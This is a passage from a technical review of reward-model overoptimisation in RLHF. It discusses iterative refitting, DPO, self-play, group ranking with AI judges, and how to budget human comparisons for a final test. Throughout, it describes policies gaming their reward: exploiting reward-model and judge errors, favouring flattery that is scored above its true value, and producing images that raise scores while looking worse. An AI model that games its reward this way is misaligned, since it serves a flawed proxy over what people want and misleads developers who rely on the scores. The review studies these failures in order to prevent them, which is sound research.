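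After one round, the policy's gold reward collapsed once its KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and ended below zero. After four rounds, each restarted from the original policy, the gold reward stayed positive at those divergences however the team combined the data. These are far above the few nats that Aouad and colleagues recommend, but reinforcement learning diverges much further than best-of-n sampling for the same gain.

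Keeping all the comparisons worked best, leading consistently between about 50 and 200 nats. A sample of constant size from all rounds came second, slightly ahead of using only the latest round. By the last round, the full collection was four times as large as either alternative, so part of its lead comes from quantity. But the fourth round had no more data than the first, and the policy trained on that round alone still avoided the collapse. This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. The experiment didn't test 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's responses, so it doesn't show what the same total would have achieved without the loop.

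In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained their predictor only on the most recent 3,000 answers, so that old answers would not outweigh new ones. Those 3,000 were still more than half of the total, and the predictor trained continuously while the policy kept changing. A developer who refits from scratch in each round has less reason to discard old answers, except to limit training time, which otherwise grows with every round.

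The policy that each round started from mattered just as much. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable option and gave an improvement in every round. When training continued from the latest policy on the same data, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. One reason is that long optimisation leaves a policy with little variety in its responses, so it produces few alternatives for a better reward model to favour. Starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters gave steady improvement, but it did not catch up with restarting and could not recover the worst runs.

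Restarting wastes the computation of earlier rounds and limits how far a policy can improve, but the reward model keeps what it learned from the comparisons. Restarting is therefore usually worthwhile when human judgement is the developer's scarcest resource.

With the small models (160 million parameters), ranking by the average or lowest score of the reward models from all rounds did nearly as well as ranking by a single model trained on all the data. Gains shrank after the third round, and every configuration still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of fitted and gold rewards, not only their averages. The mismatch grew again at high divergence in every round, most rapidly in the first.

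The loop is not guaranteed to settle down. The known theorem about repeated retraining assumes that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the data collected next. An optimiser can break this assumption. For example, if the reward model is a line and its slope changes from just above zero to just below, the policy moves from x = 3 to x = 0.

### When retraining reinforces an error

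Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that the ordinary loop leaves out part of the optimisation problem. The policy determines the data for the next reward model, but the optimiser treats the current one as fixed. They work out what a policy would maximise if it took its own influence into account. When the reward model fits numerical scores by least squares, the answer for a response with fitted score Û and true utility U is

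effective reward = Û − k(Û − U),

where k measures how much retraining on that response would change the scores of the policy's typical outputs. If k is positive, an overrated response loses some of its appeal, because producing it would lead to a correction that lowers later scores. Take the flattering responses from the earlier example, with a fitted score of 4 and a true utility of −2. At k = 0.5 their effective reward is 1, and at k = 1 it is −2, the true utility.

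A policy trained without this term favors the overrated responses. Gauthier and colleagues show that retraining on those responses can then reinforce the error, and they call the result alignment collapse. In their small-scale tests, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true utility, like the straight line in the example with x. To prevent it, they add an approximation of the missing term to the training objective as a penalty. They report that this worked in controlled environments and with a 1-billion-parameter language model.

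Their basic analysis assumes that the reward model trains only on the current policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues found this the least effective of the ways they tried to combine data, so a developer can probably avoid some of the danger just by keeping old comparisons. The correction also depends on the new feedback being right. If the judges rate flattery as highly as the reward model scores it, retraining won't fix the error.

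### New responses with old judgements

Many experiments on language models compare "online" training, in which the policy keeps generating new responses, with "offline" training on a fixed set. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) made this comparison carefully in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They labelled four public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which stood in for the true preferences. The offline method trained a policy on these labelled pairs. The online method first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label new responses from the policy during training. Both methods used the same loss function.

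Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at any given KL divergence. With both methods, performance rose and then fell. The team then tested five explanations for the gap.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees more varied responses | Save all its labelled responses, shuffle them and train offline on them | little improvement, except on chat data |
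| The fixed responses are too poor | Replace them with responses from the final online policy | win rate stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy as a judge with its win rate | offline policies judged better but wrote worse responses |
| The loss function causes the gap | Train only on the better response of each pair | gap remained, except on chat data |
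| The policy is too small | Increase it from 770 million to 11 billion parameters | gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the saved responses in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, and shuffling them a little did no harm. Shuffling them thoroughly removed most of the advantage, even though the policy saw the same responses with the same labels. The benefit came from learning from responses close to those the policy was producing at the time. Offline training also worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the policy's starting point. But with a different loss function, shuffled data did about as well as the online run, so variety explains more of the online advantage in some settings than in others.

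The online method in this experiment received no fresh comparisons. It learned about the true preferences only from the pairs that the offline method also had, and a fitted model labelled the new responses. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for training on new responses but provides little evidence about the value of new judgements. New judgements would help where the policy has moved away from the original data, because the fitted model became less accurate there.

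*Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) later reported the same ordering on three chat benchmarks, where methods that used the model's own new responses clearly beat those limited to fixed data. Its method generates new responses only where they are predicted to help, which took 53% less time than an online version of DPO. A developer could apply the same idea to human judgements and skip prompts on which the policy has stopped changing.

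### What exploration can guarantee

In the experiments so far, the policy simply follows the fitted utility. Theorists have asked when this is enough to find the best policy. The classic alternative is optimism, which scores each policy by the highest utility that the data still allow. Optimism is a sensible way to choose what to compare, whereas its opposite, pessimism, is a sensible way to choose what to release. In the earlier example with responses a, b and c, a pessimist rejects c because its only support is one lucky win. An optimist tries c for the same reason, and learns that it is bad after twenty more comparisons with a, of which c would win only about five.

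Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound for an optimistic learner that sees one score per run. To come within ε of the best policy, it needs on the order of

C × d × H³ / ε²

runs, where H is the number of steps in a run and d measures how complicated the utility and value functions can be. C is the largest factor by which any policy can favour a situation and action compared with the best possible spread of data. Unlike the coverage coefficient, it depends on the task and not on the data a developer happens to have. They extend the analysis to comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, with equivalent efficiency.

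With C = 10, d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10 million runs, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If a whole response counts as one step (H = 1), it gives 10,000. The formula is more useful for estimating how the number of runs scales; for example, halving the permitted error quadruples it.

Chen and colleagues also show that a learner which first fits a utility and only then explores optimistically can fail completely. The fitted utility may send the learner to a region where more runs never provide the information needed to correct the fit. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the utility and the plan together. For problems with a single action per prompt, however, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a learner can learn efficiently by sampling from its current best estimates, without any bonus for uncertainty. This is closer to what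 developers of language models do. But such a guarantee holds only under its assumptions about the preferences, and the looping line in the example with x shows what can happen when the model cannot represent the preferences.

### AI judges and reward models that label their own data

Human comparisons are slow, so developers often ask a language model which of two responses is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that these labels are easy to scale but may inherit the model's biases.

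Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the reward model and use language models to watch for exploitation of it. At intervals during training, one model reads the policy's outputs and writes penalties for bad behaviour that the reward model seems to score highly. A judge then applies the penalties to every output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising its score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. Training with the penalties could go on for longer and gave better results. The penalties still helped after the team had retrained the reward model on the behaviours found. This looks like a good way to catch faults that a language model can recognise, though it offers no protection against faults that the language model also rates highly.

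Other methods update the reward model without any outside judge. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes one and describes a general shift towards training the policy and the reward model together. The best-documented example is R2M, the Real-Time Aligned Reward Model of Huang and colleagues, from January 2026. It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally while processing a response. After each training step, R2M pairs the responses to a prompt that the reward model scored highest and lowest, treats the higher-scored one as preferred, and trains a small part of the reward model on that pair. A second term in the objective pushes the scores of responses to the same prompt further apart.

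Compared with the same training using a frozen reward model, R2M raised the win rate on a chat benchmark from 30.2% to 38.2% for a Llama model and from 26.0% to 31.2% for a Qwen model. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6% and 77.4% respectively. The hidden states seem to matter, because the method did much worse when random noise replaced them. Self-made labels alone helped slightly in chat but lowered the win rate in a summarisation task from 75.3% to 66.9%, whereas the full method raised it to 81.6%.

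These gains are real, but they don't come from new information about what people want. If the reward model gives a flattering response the highest score in its group, R2M records that response as the winner and trains the reward model to prefer it by a wider margin. Such labels can remove some random errors by making a mostly accurate model more consistent, but they reinforce systematic errors such as a preference for flattery.

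A fitted judge predicts human preferences from earlier data, so its answers are not fresh human comparisons, even when the responses are new. Its predictions are least reliable where the policy has moved furthest from those data, which is also where the developer most needs accurate comparisons. Asking the judge more often doesn't help. Suppose people prefer a flattering response to a plain one 30% of the time and the judge picks it 80% of the time. A thousand answers from the judge give 80% with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, still far from the 30% the developer wants to measure. Averaging reduces the effect of different people's random mistakes but not of a bias that the judge repeats in every answer, and an optimiser can search for responses that trigger that bias. A large language model encodes more about quality than a small reward model fitted to a few thousand comparisons,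 so its labels may well improve a policy, but they cannot show that people agree with them.

Repeated retraining also makes reused held-out human comparisons less useful as a check. Liu and colleagues compare the retraining loop to adaptive data analysis, in which earlier results determine what the analyst looks at next. If a developer uses the same held-out comparisons in every round to decide which reward model to keep and when to stop, those comparisons gradually become part of the training.

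An AI judge can still save human effort by helping to choose which pairs people compare. When the judge and the utility model disagree about a pair, at least one is wrong about which response most people prefer, and asking people shows which. When they agree, people still need to check a random sample, because both models may have the same bias.

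## Whether methods without a separate utility avoid the problem

Pessimism, penalties and repeated refitting all keep the fitted utility and are meant to limit the damage from its errors. Developers can instead train a policy without a separate utility, hoping to leave the optimiser no fitted utility to exploit. In self-play, a policy learns to win comparisons against its own outputs, judged by a pairwise preference model. In direct training, the developer adjusts the policy until it agrees with a stored set of comparisons. In group ranking, a judge compares several outputs of the current policy, and the policy learns to produce more outputs like the winners.

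| Approach | What learns from human comparisons | What has to extrapolate | Where fresh human comparisons can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | a pairwise preference model | the preference model, to pairs nobody has judged | people judge new pairs during training, or the developer refits the model |
| Direct training | the policy itself | the policy, to responses outside the stored pairs | the developer adds new pairs and trains again |
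| Group ranking | the judge, usually before training starts | the judge, to the policy's latest outputs | people check or replace the judge's answers |

Each approach relies on something that has to extrapolate, so none is safe from overoptimisation by design.

### Self-play

When policies beat each other in a circle, some lottery over them is still unbeaten. Self-play trains a policy towards that lottery when there are far too many responses to list. It uses the same two-player game, with the judge's preferences as the payoff, and looks for the policy A that does best against its toughest opponent:

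choose A to maximise min over B of Pr(τ_A ≻ τ_B).

Researchers call the solution a von Neumann winner. Because both players have the same options, one policy can play both sides. In a simple training step, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each response y by exp(ηw), where w is the win rate of y against the current policy and η sets the step size. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

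Suppose people prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁, each by two to one, and the current policy gives y₁ half the time and the other two a quarter each. Against this policy, y₁ wins 50% of comparisons, y₂ wins 46% and y₃ wins 54%, so the step makes y₃ more common. Once y₃ is common, y₂ starts to win more often, and later y₁ does.

The policy may keep repeating this cycle. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) credits *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) with a proof that an equal mixture of all the policies produced along the way approximates the unbeaten lottery. Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, avoids storing all these policies. Each new policy plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, and *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) notes that the latest policy then converges without averaging. It converges to the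 solution of a game with a KL penalty, so an opponent far from the reference policy may still beat it. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of game to image generators and adds a second penalty that keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

### What self-play can still exploit

In the example with x, people compared only answers with a level of detail below 0.8, where more detail is always better. A pairwise preference model can easily learn from these comparisons that more detailed answers tend to win. In self-play, a policy at x = 1 then loses to one at x = 2, which loses to one at x = 3, the highest level allowed. The policy at x = 3 is a von Neumann winner under the fitted model, although nearly everyone prefers x = 0.8 to it.

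*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) gives a bound with the same dependence on the data. Its method draws N responses from the reference policy, compares every pair with a fitted preference model, and computes an unbeaten lottery over the responses. The bound is on the duality gap, which is 0.1 if the strongest opponent wins 55% of the time and 0.2 if it wins 60%. Like the regret bound for a fitted utility, this bound grows in proportion to the model's error multiplied by a coverage coefficient. The method also needs many more model calls than scoring does, because 100 responses form 4,950 pairs.

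Self-play also has no fitted score, so the developer can't notice the problem by seeing the score rise while fresh comparisons show no improvement. Two copies of the same policy win about equally often, so the self-play win rate stays near 50% whether the policy improves or gets worse. The developer has to compare the policy with an older version to see any change.

A pairwise preference model may also generalise less well than a utility model. For 1,000 responses to a prompt, a Bradley–Terry model has to learn 999 independent utility gaps, while an unrestricted model, which allows any pattern of preferences, has 499,500 probabilities. A neural network doesn't learn each of these separately. But if y₁ beats y₂ and y₂ beats y₃, it follows in a Bradley–Terry model that y₁ beats y₃, while an unrestricted model has to learn this from data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*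 (2023) criticises Bradley–Terry and similar models for imposing this rule, since real preferences may break it. When people's preferences do follow the rule, a model that ignores it makes less use of the information in the comparisons.

The survey also notes that Munos and colleagues assume in their theory that the preference model is known. In their experiments, they trained policies against one fitted preference model and evaluated them with another, built from a much larger language model. This is a better test than reusing the first model, but the two models may still share errors.

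### Self-play with people as the judges

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that self-play does not need a fitted preference model. Two players each act in their own copy of the environment, without seeing the other copy. The reward for a pair of runs is the probability that people prefer the first run to the second. If neither player can gain by changing policy, both policies are von Neumann winners in the original problem.

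When people's preferences depend only on how each run ends, the players can use existing reinforcement learning algorithms designed for rewards that change from round to round. After each pair of runs, one person compares the two endings, and the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser 0. The players have no fitted preference model to exploit, but every round needs a new comparison. If the algorithm's total regret after K rounds is at most c√K, then K = (4c/ε)² rounds are enough for a duality gap of ε. With c = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 160,000 comparisons.

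The same work describes a way to use fewer comparisons by assuming a utility. The method keeps the set of all utility functions consistent with people's answers so far. When the learner produces a new run, the method checks whether these functions give roughly the same difference in utility between that run and a fixed reference run. If they do, the learner receives that difference as its reward. Otherwise, people compare the two runs several times, and the method updates the set. The number of comparisons then depends on how hard the utility is to learn, not on how many runs the learner needs to find a good policy.

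To find the policy with the highest expected utility from comparisons, the developer has to know the curve that turns utility gaps into choice probabilities. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that the best policy can remain undetermined if she doesn't, even when she has narrowed the curve down to two candidates. Their bound on the number of comparisons needed also depends on the slope of the curve at its flattest point. The logistic curve is almost flat for large gaps, so the bound is about 870 times as large when utility gaps reach 5 as when they reach 1. Self-play doesn't need the curve, but it aims for the best win rate rather than the highest expected utility.

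### The utility inside a directly trained policy

DPO fits no separate utility model, but its policy implies a utility. The best policy A under a KL penalty of strength β weights the responses of the reference policy R by exp(U(y)/β), and solving for the utility gives

U(y) = β log(Pr_A(y) / Pr_R(y)) + a constant.

The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison between two of them. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the policy until the model's predictions fit the stored comparisons. It therefore fits a utility and optimises the policy in one stage, without generating any responses.

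When β is small, fitting the comparisons can change the policy a lot. If people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the utility gap is 1. With β = 0.1, the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's must be about 22,000 times what it is under the reference policy. With β = 1, it must be 2.7 times as large.

The comparisons also leave much of the policy undetermined. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give an example with three responses in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. One comparison favours y₁ over y₂, another favours y₂ over y₁, and nobody has judged y₃. If the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equally often, the new policy fits the comparisons best as long as it also gives them equally often. It can give each half the time, or give each 1% of the time and y₃ the remaining 98%.

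A separate utility model would have just as little information about y₃. But reinforcement learning would have to produce and score y₃ before making it common, so the developer could notice it, penalise it or ask people about it. DPO can make y₃ common without anyone having looked at it.

Rafailov and colleagues also saw this in a small test problem, where they trained a network on a single comparison between two sequences, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three methods gave substantial probability to some sequences outside the data, while the probabilities of both compared sequences fell. Such a fall is not always harmful, since with language models, win rates improved at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and declined only later.

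### Overoptimisation in direct training

For the main experiment, the team trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using each of the three methods with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic curve in the square root of the divergence fitted them about as well.

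In the runs with the weakest KL constraint, the best win rates usually came after only a quarter of the data, so overoptimisation can begin before the policy has trained on most of the comparisons. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no decline with IPO. This may be because, when people have judged a pair only once, DPO can always improve its fit by widening the utility gap, whereas IPO's fit is best at a fixed gap.

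Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among models of the same size, a policy's training loss and its accuracy at predicting which response people preferred were almost unrelated to its win rate. A developer therefore can't use these numbers to decide when to stop training. Response length also explained more of the variation in implied utilities for smaller models than for larger ones.

GPT-4 was the only judge in the main experiment, and the models were small by current standards. But DPO's win rate also rose and then fell in later tests by Barla and colleagues (2026). *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a reason to expect problems even if people compare the initial policy's own outputs, because those outputs stop being typical of the policy once training changes it.

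### Inverse preference learning

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, extend direct training to agents that take many actions in a row. Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a Q-function, where Q(s, a) is the total reward that the agent expects after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The reward for the action itself is then

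r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next situation).

An action's reward equals its Q-value, the expected total from taking it, minus γ times the expected value of the next situation. For example, if the Q-value is 5, the next situation is worth 4 and γ is 1, the reward is 1. For a fixed policy, each Q-function therefore corresponds to exactly one reward function. Hejna and Sadigh put this expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model and fit the Q-function directly to stored comparisons of short clips, while repeatedly improving the policy. When each run has only one step, the method becomes DPO.

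The fit needs an extra term because the comparisons cannot determine the overall level of reward. Adding 1 to the reward for every step changes no prediction about two clips of equal length, but with γ = 0.99 it raises every Q-value by 100, and training may never converge. Hejna and Sadigh add a penalty on large implied rewards, which also pulls rewards towards zero where the comparisons provide little information. Zero is a neutral guess, so the penalty does not make the method pessimistic about unfamiliar actions.

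On robotics and control benchmarks, some of which used human comparisons, the method performed about as well as methods with large, complex reward models. It needed fewer networks, and its results varied less between runs. These are good reasons to use it, but the policy still depends on a utility fitted to stored comparisons and can exploit errors in that utility.

### Ranking a group of outputs

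Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and scores them. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then updates the policy to make outputs with high normalised scores more likely.

This normalisation makes small differences count as much as large ones. Scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 give the last output a normalised score of 1.73, exactly as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that this leads image generators to exploit reward models, because tiny, meaningless differences between similar images produce strong training signals. They replace the scores with win rates. A judge model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that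 it wins. This is self-play with a handful of samples, because the win rate estimates how often an image beats a random output of the current policy.

However, Pref-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so win rates don't remove the amplification. Scores of 0.800, 0.801, 0.802 and 0.803 become win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and both sets give the same normalised rewards. Ranking does limit the effect of a single inflated score. In a group of eight, such a score can produce a normalised reward of up to 2.65, but if the judge ranks all eight in a clear order, the winner always gets 1.53. A win rate also averages seven comparisons, which reduces the effect of the judge's random mistakes.

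Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev in several ways and tested how well its images followed instructions. One test, UniGenBench, uses the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro as the marker. Gemini's marks agreed with the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time on a sample of 400 items.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval, a second test |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
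| Scores from the reward model UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| The same scores turned into win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 70.5 |

In the third row, the reward model is the same and only the form of the reward changes. That change accounts for 0.7 of the 5.8 points that Pref-GRPO gains over ordinary scores on UniGenBench, and for 0.8 of the 3.2 points on GenEval. Most of the improvement came from using a different judge, which may be better because it is given both images at once or because it is a better model.

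The evidence that exploitation fell is weaker. When the team trained on another reward model, HPSv2, the HPSv2 score kept rising while the images became oversaturated and the UniGenBench result fell to 58.8, below the starting model's. Three independent measures of image quality still gave these images slightly higher scores than the originals. Training on UnifiedReward scores made the images unnaturally dark, yet every reported measure improved. Turning the scores into win rates greatly reduced the darkening, but the evidence for this is a set of example images. A blind comparison by people of images from both training runs would be more convincing.

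Pref-GRPO also still worked with 10% of the judge's decisions reversed at random, scoring 67.9 on UniGenBench. But random reversals cancel out over many comparisons, while a consistent preference for darker images does not.

The extra comparisons take time. With eight images per group, the judge handled 112 requests in each training step and took 7 seconds, compared with 32 requests and 3 seconds for scoring. With 16 images, it handled 480 requests instead of 64.

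### Cheaper rankings through tournaments

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, train language-model agents on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip, and use a tournament to reduce the number of comparisons. The agent first makes one attempt without randomness, and the judge compares each of its other attempts with this one. These results seed a knockout tournament, so that good attempts don't eliminate each other early. For N attempts, the two stages take 2N − 2 comparisons, or 30 for a group of 16, instead of 120 for all pairs. The judge assesses each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for whichever attempt comes first.

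With eight attempts per group, ArenaRL's tournament did almost as well as comparing every pair. The agent trained with the tournament produced travel plans that won 32.5% of comparisons with reference plans from stronger models, compared with 32.9% for the agent trained by comparing every pair. With 16 attempts per group, the tournament result rose to 41.8%. GRPO with ordinary scores reached only 16.4%, the same as before reinforcement learning. On research tasks, the ArenaRL agent produced a valid answer 99% of the time and the GRPO agent 17%.

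These gains are large, but they do not isolate the effect of ranking, because the judge in *ArenaRL* read the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the judge for GRPO saw only the final answer. *ArenaRL* reached 20.8% even with two attempts per group. At that group size, GRPO's normalisation turns any two unequal scores into 1 and −1, exactly as ranking does, so any gain over GRPO must come from the judge choosing the better attempt more often.

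One of the two models that evaluated the results had also judged the attempts during training. Zhang and colleagues report that AI and human evaluations agreed 73.9% of the time, so the gain probably does not come entirely from exploiting the judge. They also tested *ArenaRL* on real travel requests from the map service Amap, where an unspecified business measure rose from 69% to 80%. But they did not compare the judge's ratings with an independent measure during longer training, so the experiment does not show whether the policy would eventually exploit the judge. GRPO's main problem in these tests was a lack of progress, which ranking may solve without making exploitation less likely.

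### Separating the form of the reward from the source of the data

In the example with x, the form of the reward and the source of the data can vary separately, which makes the comparison cleaner. A straight-line utility and a pairwise preference model that favours detail both lead the optimiser to x = 3 when the only data are the old comparisons below x = 0.8. Both can avoid x = 3 when given fresh comparisons of it, so the new information prevents the failure.

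The two methods do differ in how many fresh comparisons they need. People prefer x = 1 to x = 0.8 only 51% of the time, so a developer who compares the two policies directly needs about 10,000 judgements to be confident of the difference. Fitting a parabola to the utility can locate the peak with fewer judgements, because comparisons at other values of x also help determine the curve, but this depends on the utility really having that shape.

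Direct comparison has benefits that fresh data alone can't provide. A pairwise preference model can represent cyclic preferences and doesn't require a known function relating utility differences to choices. Ranking also keeps one inflated score from dominating a group, and the ablation in *Pref-GRPO* suggests that this helps slightly. Judges may also find it easier to compare two similar outputs than to score each one alone, which would help explain the gains in both group-ranking experiments.

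These benefits mostly concern noise and preferences that don't fit one scale. They don't extend to systematic errors, because a judge that prefers flattery will also prefer it in a tournament. DPO gets none of the relational benefits, since it assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and because it trains on stored comparisons, it is as exposed to errors outside the data as a separate utility model. The developer can drop the separate utility for simplicity or to allow cyclic preferences, but she still needs people to judge what the new policy does.

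## Dividing a comparison budget and testing the final policy

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 human comparisons. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of open reward models, annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. At those rates, 10,000 comparisons would take about a month and cost $1,000 to $7,000. The developer has to divide the comparisons among fitting a utility model, updating it as the policy changes, and testing the policy she wants to release. She should plan the test first, because she can calculate how many comparisons it needs with simple arithmetic.

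### How many comparisons a test needs

In the final test, people compare the new policy with the current one. A common standard is 5% significance and 80% power. Such a test reports a difference between two equally good policies 5% of the time, and misses a real difference of the planned size one time in five. If the new policy's true win rate is p, the test needs

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

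comparisons.

| True win rate | Comparisons per policy | Policies that 10,000 comparisons can test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 | 51 |
| 55% | about 780 | 12 |
| 53% | about 2,200 | 4 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | 2 |
| 51% | about 19,600 | none |

The last column assumes that the developer uses no comparisons for fitting. She also has to fix n in advance, because if she checks the result at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as it looks significant, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%.

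### When to skip the utility

A developer with five finished policies and no plans to train more doesn't need a utility. She can use 1,000 comparisons on each policy to pick the best, and have 4,900 left for a final test that can detect a win rate of 52%. A short search, such as trying three settings of one parameter, doesn't need a utility either. A search that scores thousands of candidates needs one because people can't judge them all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions two further advantages of a separate reward model: developers can test it on its own, and the agent can learn from runs that nobody has labelled.

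Costly errors are another reason to compare finished policies directly instead of optimising a utility, although the developer must then count severe failures separately.

The utility's scale may also be doubtful. Liu and colleagues note that developers either fix the scale by convention or use the fitted utility only for the comparisons and rankings it implies. A developer can check how much the scale matters by refitting the utility with a different curve in place of the Bradley–Terry curve. If the order of the candidate policies changes, the ranking depends on the assumed curve, and she should compare the policies directly.

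### A budget of 10,000

If the developer does need a utility, she could divide the budget like this:

1. Set aside 1,600 comparisons for the final test, and another 1,000 for severe failures and slower, more careful checks.
2. Fit the utility to 3,000 comparisons of the starting policy's outputs.
3. Train the policy within a limited KL budget, collect 800 comparisons of its latest outputs and refit. Do this three times.
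4. Compare five finalists with the current policy, using 400 comparisons for each.
5. Test the best finalist once, on new prompts.

The first fit needs a few thousand comparisons because the reward models of Gao and colleagues were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. If the developer can start from an existing reward model, she can move most of the 3,000 to the refreshes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* needed 290,000 carefully curated pairs to beat the best earlier open model, while adding 12 million uncurated pairs to its initial data brought almost no improvement. A developer with 10,000 comparisons can't match that breadth, so she should use them on her own policy's outputs and label them carefully.

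In each refresh, about 200 of the 800 comparisons should be random pairs that set the new policy against the previous one. These estimate the win rate to within 7 percentage points, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a small decline.

This plan uses 5,400 comparisons for fitting and refreshing. Using all 10,000 that way would gain little. With p = 0.01, the formula of Aouad and colleagues gives an upper limit on improvement of 3.1σ for 5,400 comparisons and 3.3σ for 10,000.

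The exact division of the comparison budget probably matters less than reserving some of it for a final test. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studies the related question of how to divide annotation between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A wide range of splits came within 2–10% of the best one, and the range was wider for larger models. The experiment did not vary the size of a final test, so it supports flexibility only in dividing the training comparisons.

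Held-out comparisons from the original data can't replace the final test, because they don't represent the policy that the optimiser chose. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case like the example with x in which checking against held-out data turns up no problem, even though the true gain is zero.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose all five finalists are as good as the current policy. With 400 comparisons each, their measured win rates have a standard error of 2.5 points, and the highest of the five is 52.9% on average. If the developer instead spreads the same 2,000 comparisons over twenty equally good finalists, the highest is 59.3% on average. With more candidates, one is more likely to score high by chance, as in best-of-n sampling, and fewer comparisons per candidate make each measured win rate noisier.

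Real differences between finalists reduce the problem but don't remove it. For normally distributed results, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured results, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the average of the highest of K standard normal draws (1.16 for five). The formula leaves out any error that all the candidates share. Suppose the finalists' true win rates average 53% and have a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner then measures 56.7% on average, while its true win rate averages 54.5%.

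Testing the winner on 1,600 fresh comparisons corrects this, because good and bad luck are then equally likely and the results centre on its true win rate. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) proves that if every score has helped to choose the winner, no calculation from those scores alone is guaranteed to give an unbiased estimate of the winner's value. One fresh score of the winner makes an unbiased estimate possible, though a single score is very noisy.

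A second sample also avoids some of the extra comparisons needed to test every finalist. If the developer strictly tested all five, they would have to allow for five chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction lowers the significance level to 1% for each finalist, which raises the number of comparisons per finalist from 780 to about 1,170. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies a similar correction to every pair of models, including pairs the user might prefer not to report.

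*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates choosing a winner from estimating its value. Suppose two policies have true win rates of 54% and 52%, but measured win rates of 55% and 56%. The developer picks the second and overstates its win rate by 4 points. Her regret is the 2 points of true win rate she loses by not picking the first. In the paper's simulations, choosing by the uncorrected results kept regret lowest, so the developer should use all 2,000 selection comparisons to choose.

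If the developer can't collect a second sample, she can use cross-fitting, which means choosing a winner on one half of the data, measuring it on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. Berman and colleagues found that this removed bias best when the options were similar. However, correcting for bias can add so much uncertainty that she can no longer tell whether the winner beats the current policy. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes how to compute valid confidence intervals for the winner from the original sample.

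Even a second sample overstates the improvement if the developer reports only the tests that succeed. With 1,600 comparisons, a policy with a true win rate of 52% passes 36% of the time, and its average result when it passes is 53.3%. She should therefore report the result whether or not the policy passes. She also can't keep testing new candidates until one passes, because that is another way of picking the luckiest candidate.

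### Designing the comparison

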